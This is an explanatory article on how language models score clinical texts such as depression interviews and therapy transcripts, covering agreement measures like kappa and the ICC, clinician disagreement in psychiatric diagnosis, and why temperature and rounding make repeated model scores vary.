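# Language models as raters of subjective clinical text: consistency, validity and human disagreement

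## What rating clinical text involves and how agreement is measured

Rating clinical text means reading a document such as an interview transcript, a therapy transcript or a note in a patient's file and scoring it on a fixed scale. Psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants have long done this work. Researchers now also use large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can follow written instructions to give a score. A model can cheaply score thousands of transcripts more than once. The value of these scores depends on what the rater had to decide and which kind of agreement the researchers measured.

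In an invented example, an interviewer asks a patient about the past two weeks, and the patient says, "I sleep badly, maybe four nights a week. Friends still ask me to football and I say I'm busy. It's easier. They'd manage fine without me." The interviewer replies, "That sounds lonely."

A clinician wants to score the sleep item of the eight-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8) for a patient who reports sleeping badly four nights a week. The item runs from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). In *PHQ-8 Days*, Dhingra, Kroenke and colleagues (2011) match each score to a number of days in a two-week period: 0 for up to 1 day, 1 for 2 to 6 days, 2 for 7 to 11 days, and 3 for 12 to 14 days. Four bad nights a week is eight in two weeks, so the item scores 2. Three a week would be six, which scores 1.

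That score rests on something the patient stated, though with a "maybe". The item on lost interest is harder to score. The patient mentions turning down football but not losing interest in it, and people also turn down football because they are tired or short of money. One clinician gives 0 because the patient reported no such symptom. Another reads the excuse as withdrawal and gives 2. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, wrote both policies into instructions for models that filled in the PHQ-8 from interviews. One instruction was to count only symptoms that the participant explicitly reported and treat the rest as absent. Another was to use every cue, including tone, word choice and avoidance.

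Anyone can check a sleep score by pointing to a line in the transcript, but two careful readers can disagree about severity, risk or empathy without either having misread the text. "They'd manage fine without me" may be self-pity or a hint of suicidal thinking. A clinician in the room would ask, which a reader of the transcript can't do. Someone assessing the interviewer has to decide whether the response "That sounds lonely" shows empathy or misses a warning.

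### Who rates what, and why

Patients normally fill in the PHQ-8 themselves, so a clinician or model that completes it from a transcript is estimating how the patient would have answered. The eight answers add up to a total between 0 and 24. Doctors use the total to screen for depression in primary care, and researchers use it in population surveys, as *Trends in depressive symptoms in Germany’s adult population 2008–2023* describes. The usual threshold, the score at which a rating triggers a decision such as a referral, is 10.

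The Hamilton scale, or HAM-D, is designed for clinicians to complete. According to the notes printed with the *Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HDRS)* (2011), the standard version covers 17 symptoms over the past week and takes 20 to 30 minutes, and drug trials usually admit only patients who score 20 or more. In the psychotherapy trial behind *Avoidant Personality Traits and Avoidant Coping*, however, trained research assistants did the rating and patients could enter with a score of 14. The trial later used the same scale to measure the outcome. The *Montgomery and Asberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS)* has ten items scored 0 to 6. Its form describes only the even-numbered scores, and the rater decides when a patient falls between two of them.

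Both clinician scales rely on signs that a transcript leaves out. On the HAM-D mood item, a patient who spontaneously talks about feeling hopeless scores 2, while one who shows it through face, posture, voice or weeping scores 3. The first MADRS item, "apparent sadness", also depends on facial expression and posture. A model given only the transcript has no direct evidence of these signs unless the interviewer remarked on them.

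The stakes are highest in drug trials, where poor rating can make the difference between a failed trial and one in which the drug beats placebo. In *Major Depressive Disorder* (2018), a draft guidance for drug developers, the US Food and Drug Administration calls clinician-rated measures the current standard. It lists the HAM-D and MADRS among the primary endpoints it has accepted, the main results on which a trial succeeds or fails. *The MADRS Pipeline* (Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues, 2026) describes how trained raters interview patients for about 40 minutes and score them on the spot, and how a separate team then scores the patients again from recordings.

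Therapy-quality scales rate the therapist's work or the interaction between therapist and client. Supervisors use them to give trainees feedback, and researchers use them to check whether therapists delivered the treatment being studied. The raters, usually called coders, tend to be graduate students or practising therapists. For *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), three coders with two years of counselling training each scored 96 samples of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. They judged how far the counsellor kept to the goal and how well the counsellor attuned to the client. Coders often need a lot of preparation. In *Reframe Your Life Story* (2025), coders marked "innovative moments" in therapy transcripts, which are points where a client steps outside the usual story of the problem. Before their agreement was measured, they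 studied the theory, practised on worked examples, coded under supervision and debated ambiguous cases as a group.

Ratings of personal narratives are the least strictly defined. Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns vs. Patients*, asked three psychiatrists and three psychotherapists to read seven life-story interviews, name a diagnosis in their own words and rate the severity of any personality disorder from 0 to 3. To study how people make sense of their lives, personality researchers score similar texts for qualities such as agency, warmth or emotional intensity, which can't be determined by counting the days a symptom occurred.

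### Agreement with oneself and agreement with others

A rater is a person or a configured model that assigns a score to a text. A model's configuration consists of its version, the prompt (the written instruction), the text supplied, the answer format, the scoring rule and the software. A run is one scoring of one text by one configuration.

Repeatability is agreement between scores when the same rater rates the same text again. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) describe it for human raters as one observer assessing the same patients several times under identical conditions. Reproducibility is agreement when a stated part of the configuration changes. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) adapted both ideas from FDA draft guidance in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*. They measured repeatability by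 running each model 100 times on each case with the same prompt and settings, and reproducibility by comparing five different prompts.

Inter-rater reliability is how well different raters' scores of the same texts agree. Medical statisticians sometimes call this reproducibility, so it helps to check what a study varied.

Validity is how far a score measures what it is meant to measure and supports the way people use it. Researchers usually test it against a criterion, an outside measure such as an expert panel's mean or a patient questionnaire. Fodor and colleagues compared their system's scores with those of the expert reviewers. Lin compared models with participants' PHQ-8 answers from before the interview, which are a screening result and not a diagnosis. Accuracy depends on the criterion, so a model could do well against one of these and badly against the other. A rater who gives every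 patient a 2 has perfect repeatability but no validity. In the diagnostic cases that Shyr and colleagues studied, neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with accuracy.

Agreement between two scores from the same model on one transcript is comparable to agreement between two scores given by one clinician on separate occasions. Agreement between two clinicians is a different measure because it also reflects differences in their training and habits. The measures within each row of this table can be fairly compared.

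| What the comparison measures | With clinicians | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | One clinician scores the same transcript twice | One configuration, two runs |
| Agreement between raters | Two clinicians score it independently | Two configurations, for example two different models |
| Validity | A clinician's scores against a criterion | A model's scores against the same criterion |

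Some published work compares one kind of agreement with another. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a non-clinical study of AI-generated stories in five African communities, ran a model three times under identical settings and described its self-agreement as "substantially exceeding human agreement". This compares the model's repeatability with the human annotators' inter-rater reliability, which almost guarantees the model a higher score. The passages the model marked hardly ever matched the human annotators' exactly, with a strict overlap score of 0.08 out of 1 for Hausa.

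*Rolling With Resistance* compares agreement among its human coders with agreement between two automatic judges. Both figures measure agreement between different raters rather than one rater's consistency. The judges agreed far more than the coders did on goal persistence, but that doesn't show that the judges were right. Measuring a person's consistency takes extra work because they have to rate the same text twice. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate answers to clinical questions, collected repeated ratings from its annotators and reported their self-agreement separately from their agreement with one another. Drożdż and colleagues had models assess each case three times and professionals once, so their design can measure how far the professionals agreed with one another but not how consistent each one was.

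### Kappa: agreement on categories

Suppose two raters read 100 notes and answer yes or no to a single question: does this note suggest a risk of self-harm?

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Rater A: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 notes, a raw agreement of 0.80, but some of that agreement could occur by chance. Each rater says yes to 30% of the notes. If they answered at random at that rate, they would both say yes 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the time and both say no 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58.

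Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. Here the raters disagree on 20% of notes where chance would give 42%, so they avoid a little over half of the disagreement expected by chance. The raw agreement of 0.80 also hides weaker agreement on yes ratings. At least one rater said yes to 40 notes, but both said yes to only 20 of them.

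The kappa above is Cohen's, which estimates chance agreement from how often each rater says yes. Randolph's kappa assumes that random raters would pick every category equally often, and it gives 0.60 for the same 100 notes. On ordered scales such as 0 to 3, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts a three-point disagreement as worse than a one-point disagreement.

Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. Suppose both raters say yes to 2 notes and both say no to 78, while each says yes alone to 10, as before. Raw agreement is still 0.80, but chance agreement is now 0.79 and kappa drops to about 0.05. For a rare but serious finding such as suicidal intent, high raw agreement can come almost entirely from notes in which neither rater found it.

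### The intraclass correlation: agreement on scores

For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, calculate it from variances. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose several clinicians score the same group of patients on the HAM-D. Real differences between patients contribute a variance of 16. Differences between clinicians, some of whom score everyone high, contribute 4. Everything else, such as one clinician overrating the severity of one patient's symptoms, contributes 5.

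ICC = 16 / (16 + 4 + 5) = 16 / 25 = 0.64

This is the absolute-agreement version, which is lower when a clinician scores everyone high. The consistency version leaves out the 4 and gives 16 / 21, or 0.76. It suits a study that only needs to rank patients correctly. If a fixed threshold decides who gets treatment, the absolute-agreement version is more appropriate.

The ICC is higher for the average of several raters' scores than for a single rater's. In *Childhood trauma and treatment outcomes in short-term psychodynamic and cognitive behavioral therapy*, four raters scored ten recorded HAM-D interviews, and the mean of their scores had an ICC of 0.96. This implies an ICC of about 0.86 for a single rater, which is the appropriate comparison for a single score from a model.

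The ICC can be low even when raters disagree little, because it also depends on how much patients differ. Suppose the clinicians score a ward where everyone is depressed to nearly the same degree. Patients now contribute a variance of only 0.2, clinicians 0.1 and the remainder 0.3. Two clinicians who score the same patient will usually land within a point of each other on a scale that runs to 52, but the ICC is only 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33. The errors are small, but the differences between patients are even smaller, so the scores are little help in telling patients apart. For the same reason, a trial that admits only severe cases can have a lower ICC than a general clinic whose raters make errors of the same size.

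An ICC depends on both the raters and the texts they rate. In *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026), the same two models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, reached an ICC of 0.76 when scoring sections of AI-generated life stories and 0.57 when scoring real conversations. The ICC may be lower for the conversations because the models disagreed more about them or because the conversations differed less from one another, and the two figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

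### When a score leads to a decision

Kappa and the ICC compare raters with each other. Researchers mostly use three other measures to compare scores with a criterion that classifies people as having or not having a condition. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whose scores reach a chosen threshold. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whose scores fall below it. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect ranking.

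*Trends in depressive symptoms in Germany's adult population 2008–2023* cites a meta-analysis in which the self-report PHQ-8, at its threshold of 10, had a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.86 each against diagnostic interviews. Among 100 people of whom 30 are depressed, it would identify about 26 of the 30 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 70, so even the criterion in a study like Lin's misclassifies some people.

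AUC involves no threshold, so it does not detect a rater's offset, the average tendency to score above or below the criterion. Adding three points to every score a model gives leaves its AUC unchanged, because the order of the patients stays the same. But if patients are referred at a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more, everyone the model had scored at 7, 8 or 9 would now get a referral.

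## How much clinicians disagree, and why

In the 1960s, psychiatrists in the United States diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than psychiatrists in Britain, who more often diagnosed mood disorders. *Diagnostic criteria of American and British psychiatrists* (Kendell, Cooper and colleagues, 1971) tested whether the difference came from the patients or the psychiatrists. Large audiences of trained psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles watched the same videotaped diagnostic interviews with three American and five English patients.

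The American and British psychiatrists disagreed sharply about some of the eight patients. The Americans used "schizophrenia" much more broadly. They applied it to some patients whom the British would have called depressed, and to many whom the British would have diagnosed with mania, neurotic illness or a personality disorder. Everyone had heard the same questions and answers, so the difference lay in how the psychiatrists interpreted them.

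American and British psychiatrists differed over which symptoms a patient had. In *Similarities and Differences in Patient Evaluation by U.S. and U.K. Psychiatrists*, 33 American and eight British psychiatrists evaluated 23 American patients. The Americans reported almost twice as many symptoms overall, but the British reported more of certain ones, such as elation.

The patients also differed. Cooper and colleagues compared people admitted to an American state hospital and an English one. The research project's independent diagnoses were more alike across the two hospitals than the hospitals' own diagnoses, but some real differences between the patients remained. Hospital statistics mix differences between patients with differences in how clinicians diagnose them, which is why the videotapes were so useful.

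### Two clinicians, one patient

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) is the American Psychiatric Association's book of diagnostic criteria. Before publishing the fifth edition, the association tested how often two clinicians would reach the same diagnosis in ordinary practice. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes the trials, which took place at 11 sites with 279 clinicians and 2,246 patients. More than 86% of the patients had two interviews with different clinicians, between four hours and two weeks apart. The gap was meant to keep the two judgements independent without giving many patients time to recover or develop a new condition.

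The clinicians didn't know the patient's earlier diagnosis. They interviewed in their usual way and then filled in a computer checklist of the criteria. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports the results, and the table gives some of the adult results.

| Diagnosis | Kappa, sites combined | Kappa at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 |
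| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.75, 0.34 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.50, 0.39 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.42, 0.27, 0.25, 0.13 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site only |

These kappas are easier to grasp when converted into the chance that, if one clinician diagnoses a disorder, the other will too. For this type of kappa, that chance is the disorder's prevalence plus kappa times one minus the prevalence. At the Houston site, 36% of patients had major depression by the new criteria and kappa was 0.25, so the chance was 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.64, or about 52%. For PTSD at the same site, it was about 82%.

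Regier and colleagues call a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 "good". In the 1970s, Spitzer and Fleiss accepted only values above 0.7 as satisfactory. Dementia is the only diagnosis in the table that meets that standard.

Many patients had several disorders at once, and Regier and colleagues think this lowered agreement. Suppose a patient meets the criteria for PTSD, major depression, generalised anxiety and alcohol use disorder. One clinician records all four, while another decides that PTSD explains all the symptoms and records only PTSD. They agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three, which is roughly the pattern at Houston.

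Two clinicians may also disagree because patients don't tell every interviewer the same story. In the first phase of the DSM-III field trials, the overall kappa for the main psychiatric disorders was 0.78 when two clinicians shared an interview and 0.66 when they interviewed the patient separately.

### When everyone reads the same text

A rater working from a transcript can't choose what to ask the patient. Agreement between clinicians on written cases is therefore a fairer comparison for a model than agreement between clinicians who each interviewed the patient.

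Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, gave written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received two of nine cases at random and chose from a list of 30 diagnoses. Agreement was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but works with many raters who each see only some of the cases. Two doctors who read the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Psychiatrists did not agree with each other significantly more than trainees did, and years of experience made no significant difference.

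That average covers cases with very different levels of agreement. In one case, 94% of doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. In another, 41% chose obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) and 37% schizophrenia, and in a third, 45% chose personality disorder and 43% schizophrenia. Doctors disagreed most on the four of the nine cases that depicted schizophrenia or the related schizotypal disorder, so a set with more textbook depression would probably have given a higher alpha.

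Most of the doctors' answers to a difficult case fell on two or three diagnoses, so they weren't guessing at random. Boberg and colleagues suggest that some doctors fixed on a conspicuous symptom, such as an obsession, and gave too little weight to signs of psychosis. ICD-10, which the doctors were using, ranks some disorders above others, so signs of psychosis can override a diagnosis of OCD. Nobody told the doctors to work through the criteria one by one, so the study measures their usual judgement rather than how well the criteria work when people follow them.

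Doctors can disagree widely even when a guideline spells out the procedure. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) had eight doctors sort 30 invented patient notes into three levels of cardiovascular risk. Under the European guideline, a doctor normally enters the patient's age, sex, smoking status, blood pressure and cholesterol into a formula and compares the result with a threshold for the patient's age. If the patient has certain conditions, such as existing heart disease, the doctor assigns a category without using the formula.

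Three senior cardiologists set the reference answers, settling their initial disagreements on 3 of the 30 notes by discussion. The eight doctors' weighted kappas against these answers ranged from 0.15, little better than chance, to 0.93, almost perfect agreement. The kappa for all their ratings together was 0.52. With only 30 notes, some of the spread between doctors will be luck. No doctor put a low-risk patient in the highest category or a high-risk patient in the lowest.

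Ferreira Santos and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than half of clinicians regularly use a formal risk calculator, so some of the eight clinicians may have estimated the risk instead of calculating it. The calculation seems to have been the hard part. The researchers used the formula in a spreadsheet to calculate the risk from values that language models had extracted from the notes. On the 20 notes where the formula applied, the resulting categories agreed with the reference at a kappa of 0.85 to 0.90.

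### Leniency, reactions to particular cases, and the day of the rating

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgement "noise". Kahneman told Evan Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that bias is the average error and noise is how much the errors vary. He told Thought Economics that the overall error is bias squared plus noise squared.

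*How noisy is your company*, a summary of their book in strategy+business, divides noise into three components. Level noise occurs when some raters are more lenient or severe than others across all cases. Pattern noise occurs when raters react differently to particular cases. For example, a clinician whose ratings are average overall may score hostile patients as more severely ill. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments over time, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

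In the Hamilton scale (HAM-D) example used earlier to explain the ICC, the variance of 4 between clinicians is level noise. The variance of 5 from everything else combines pattern noise and occasion noise, and separating them requires having the same clinicians score the same interviews again. Suppose this rescoring shows that occasion noise is 2, which leaves 3 for pattern noise. If the clinicians as a group score 2 points higher than an expert panel, their bias squared is 4. The average squared error of a single score is then 4 (bias squared) + 4 (level noise) + 3 (pattern noise) + 2 (occasion noise) = 13.

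American psychiatrists tended to report nearly twice as many symptoms as British psychiatrists. This resembles level noise, except that the difference is between two groups of raters rather than between individuals. The British tendency to report more elation is closer to pattern noise. Adjusting for leniency could correct the difference in symptom counts but not the difference in elation.

There is much less evidence on how consistent individual clinicians are with themselves. The DSM-5 trials, described as "test-retest" studies, used a different clinician for the retest. *Intra-rater Kappa Accuracy of Prototype and ICD-10 Operational Criteria-Based Diagnoses* (Rocha Neto, Sinem and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to measuring this. Trainee psychiatrists in Rio de Janeiro rechecked their own patients' diagnoses against the formal ICD-10 criteria. Of the 144 patients analysed, 117 stayed in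 the same broad diagnostic group, a kappa of 0.77. Kappa was 0.91 for schizophrenia and related disorders but only 0.58 for personality disorders.

That 0.77 is probably higher than a blind repeat rating would give. The trainees knew their original diagnoses and may have been reluctant to overturn them. Only three of the 30 invited took part, and they had been treating these patients, many of them for a long time. The second diagnosis also used a different method from the first, so the study doesn't isolate occasion noise. A better test would give clinicians the same transcripts a few weeks apart, mixed with new ones to make the repeats harder to recognise.

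### What structured interviews, criteria and training changed

According to *The psychiatric interview*, the US–UK research also showed that a structured interview and shared diagnostic criteria could minimise the differences between the two countries' psychiatrists. A structured interview fixes the questions, while the criteria specify which symptoms count towards a diagnosis and how many are required. Training can also change how people score. In *Changes in rating behaviour during the learning of a standardized psychiatric interview*, Von Cranach and Cooper followed eight psychiatrists as they learned one such interview and found significant and consistent changes in their ratings.

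DSM-III introduced explicit diagnostic criteria into everyday psychiatry in 1980. Boberg and colleagues compared diagnostic agreement in its field trials with agreement in earlier and later studies. For schizophrenia, kappa was 0.57 in the studies that Spitzer and Fleiss reviewed in 1974, 0.81 in the DSM-III trials and 0.46 in the DSM-5 trials.

Researchers ran the DSM-5 trials differently from earlier ones, so the fall in agreement after DSM-III doesn't mean that the criteria got worse. The criteria for major depression had not changed since DSM-IV, and agreement was still poor. In the DSM-IV trials, highly trained clinicians gave structured interviews to carefully selected patients, and two clinicians often watched the same recording to check reliability. The DSM-5 trials used ordinary interviews and didn't exclude patients with several disorders or an unclear presentation. Regier and colleagues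 had expected lower agreement for those reasons.

Clinicians' usual diagnoses can also differ from those from a structured interview. *Implementing the semi-structured interview Kiddie-SADS-PL into an in-patient adolescent clinical setting* tabulates studies that compared the two in young people. In one study of 30 inpatients and six diagnoses, the median kappa was 0.50, and kappas for individual diagnoses ranged from 0.16 to 0.69.

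The Rio trainees changed few diagnoses when they went back over the criteria. Rocha Neto and colleagues take this to mean that interviewers disagree more because of how they gather information than because of how they define disorders. This explanation fits the gap in agreement between shared and separate interviews in the DSM-III trials. It fits Boberg's results less well, since those doctors all had the same information and still agreed only about half the time.

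Stricter methods also have drawbacks. *The psychiatric interview* argues that once the manuals had listed the official symptoms, psychiatrists largely forgot the rest. Agreement on a listed symptom also may not identify an illness. Regier and colleagues give the example of fever, which clinicians can measure reliably but which doesn't identify the patient's disease.

### What noise costs a drug trial, and what averaging recovers

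Noise makes a drug's effect harder to detect because it spreads out the scores in both the treatment and placebo groups. Suppose a drug lowers HAM-D scores by 2 points more than placebo does. If patients' real scores have a variance of 16, the standard deviation is 4 and the drug's effect is half a standard deviation. Adding the noise variance of 9 from the example above raises the total variance to 25 and the standard deviation to 5, so the same 2-point benefit is only 0.4 of a standard deviation.

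A trial would need about 63 patients per group without the noise, and 98 with it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the scores are noisy and the trial recruits only 63 per group, it is more likely to miss a drug that works. In general, the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the reliability of the scores.

A constant offset in scores matters less when a drug trial compares groups than when a threshold decides who gets treatment. If every rater scores every patient 2 points too high, the difference between the groups stays the same. But the drug's measured effect can be too small if a rater overlooks improvement in particular patients, or if lenient raters happen to see more of one group.

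Better training is one way to reduce noise, and averaging several raters is another. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much averaging helps. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability R of the average of k raters is:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony said that only about a quarter of a typical workplace performance rating relates to the employee's actual performance. Suppose a clinical rating were equally noisy, with a single-rater reliability of 0.25. For nine raters:

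R = 9 × 0.25 / (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 2.25 / 3 = 0.75

A reliability of 0.25 means that real differences account for one part of the variance and noise for three. Averaging nine independent ratings divides the noise by nine, from 3 to 0.33, which raises the reliability to 1 / 1.33, or 0.75. Each further gain takes more raters, with three enough to reach 0.50 but 27 needed to reach 0.90. The same formula, worked backwards, converted the ICC of 0.96 for the average of four HAM-D raters to about 0.86 for a single rater.

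The formula assumes that the raters are equally reliable, that they are all measuring the same thing, and that their errors are independent. Errors are not independent when raters confer before scoring or have learned the same mistake from the same teacher. If Kendell and colleagues had averaged the ratings of a hundred American psychiatrists and, separately, those of a hundred British psychiatrists, both averages would have been very stable, but they would still have differed on which patients had schizophrenia.

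### Disagreements that aren't mistakes

Some disagreement between clinicians is error, which kappa and the ICC don't distinguish from other disagreement. For example, a clinician who gives the patient in the invented interview a 1 for sleep has miscounted the nights. Much of the disagreement over cardiovascular risk was probably error too, because the guideline gave a procedure for reaching an answer and a spreadsheet could usually reproduce that answer.

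Other disagreements arise because the text leaves out information, as with the same patient's remark that friends would "manage fine without me." A follow-up question might settle what the patient meant, but more readers won't, since none of them can ask it. Regier and colleagues say that in live interviews, too, different clinicians and informants bring out new information, so a single assessment may not be enough for some diagnoses.

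Two clinicians can also have all the relevant information, make no mistake and still disagree. One may record PTSD alone and the other four disorders, even though they agree on the symptoms. The diagnostic rules for such cases have changed. DSM-III had a strict hierarchy in which a disorder such as major depression overrode generalised anxiety. A large population study then found that applying the hierarchy lost valuable clinical information. Later editions dropped some of its rules, so a second diagnosis that was an error in 1980 could be correct a few years later.

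Averaging works well for independent errors, but it can misrepresent this last kind of disagreement. In the invented interview, one clinician scored the patient's lost interest as 0 and another scored it as 2. The average is 1, a score neither thinks is right, and anyone who sees only the average won't know there was a disagreement to look into.

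## Why the same model can give the same text different scores

Occasion noise is hard to measure in clinicians because they may remember a patient they have already scored. A language model has no memory of an earlier run unless the software supplies it, so researchers can have one configuration score the same transcript a hundred times and count how often the score changes. Some of the variation comes from a setting the researchers choose, and some from the computers that run the model.

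### From transcript to recorded score

Suppose a researcher wants a PHQ-8 score for lost interest from the invented interview in which the patient turns down football. The software joins the instructions, the scale and the transcript into one text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses these to calculate a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and more likely tokens get higher logits. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, put a typical vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. But if the instructions ask for a single digit from 0 to 3, nearly all the probability should fall on those four digits.

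The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over every token, so the probabilities add up to 1. Here is the calculation for the lost-interest item at a temperature of 1. It uses invented logits and leaves out the rest of the vocabulary.

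| Score | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.08 | 8 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 7 | 7/20 = 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 4 | 4/20 = 0.20 |

The software then either takes the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

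Another program then extracts the score from the model's answer, and this step can fail too. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. In a pilot, the study's software couldn't extract a verdict from about 24% of one model's free-text replies, so the main study required every model to answer in a fixed format.

The researcher also needs a scoring rule, because the same four probabilities can produce different scores. The most likely answer is 1. The expected value, which weights each score by its probability, is higher:

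0 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.35 + 3 × 0.20 = 1.70

A model set to always return its most likely answer would give a 1 on every run. The score would be perfectly repeatable, but readers couldn't tell from it that the model had assigned a probability of 0.55 to a score of 2 or more.

The difference can add up over a questionnaire. If all eight PHQ-8 items had these probabilities, the most likely answers would total 8 and the expected values 13.6. Those totals fall on either side of the usual threshold of 10, so whether the patient was referred would depend only on the scoring rule. The differences won't all be in the same direction on real items, but the total gap could be nearly as large for a patient with many borderline symptoms.

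An expected value isn't necessarily a better score, because the probabilities describe what the model is likely to write, which may be a poor guide to whether the patient has lost interest in anything. Researchers would have to check them against real patients' answers. The probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because they then depend on that reasoning as well as on the transcript. The model might write mostly about the football excuse in one run and the bad sleep in another, and assign nearly all the probability to a different score each time.

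### What temperature changes

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The logits are divided by the temperature, so a value below 1 widens the gaps between them and a value above 1 narrows them. The last column gives the chance that two independent runs return the same score for the lost-interest item.

| Temperature | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Two runs agree |
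|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Even at a temperature of 0.1, two runs disagree a third of the time, because the model gave scores 1 and 2 nearly equal probabilities before the temperature was applied. If the model had given 95% to one score on an item, that item's score would hardly vary at any of the three lower temperatures.

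A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so most software decodes greedily instead. This setting isn't always available, and *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that one recent model, Kimi K2.6, rejects it. Fixing the seed, the starting point of the random number generator, can also make sampling repeatable. The same seed gives the same random numbers, but it gives the same score only if the model's probabilities are also the same.

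The most thorough evidence on how much temperature matters is non-clinical. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preregistered study, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each at a temperature of 0.7. The variance between runs was fairly small, at about 1,900 compared with 14,600 between essays. This gives a single run a repeatability of roughly 0.89, calculated in the same way as an ICC.

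Sunkavalli then repeated part of the scoring at temperature zero. Depending on the model, 38% to 100% of the variance between runs had come from using a temperature of 0.7. The registered plan included this test for only the six cheapest models, and Sunkavalli added five more afterwards.

Lowering the temperature made the models' scores more consistent but barely changed their severity, which is their offset from the human scores. Each model's severity moved by no more than 9 points out of 1,000, while the differences in severity between models were as large as 219 points. The models had to answer in at most 100 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, and a model that reasons at length could behave differently.

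*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes a smaller test with a similar pattern. A model scored 30 chatbot replies five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of its repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, but the average scores ranked the replies about equally well at each temperature. The replies were easy to rank because they came from three well-separated levels of sycophancy. Patients whose scores cluster around a referral threshold would be much harder to rank.

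### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same score

A model often gives the same transcript different scores even under greedy decoding (temperature 0), which involves no random draw. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often repeated verdicts from two older models disagreed. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut this flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

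The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A language model performs a huge number of these additions for each token.

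The resulting differences are usually too small to matter unless two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two greedy answers to the same question at the first token where they differ. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Rounding closed a gap of almost six percentage points, so it could plausibly also close the five-point gap between 1 and 2 on the lost-interest item.

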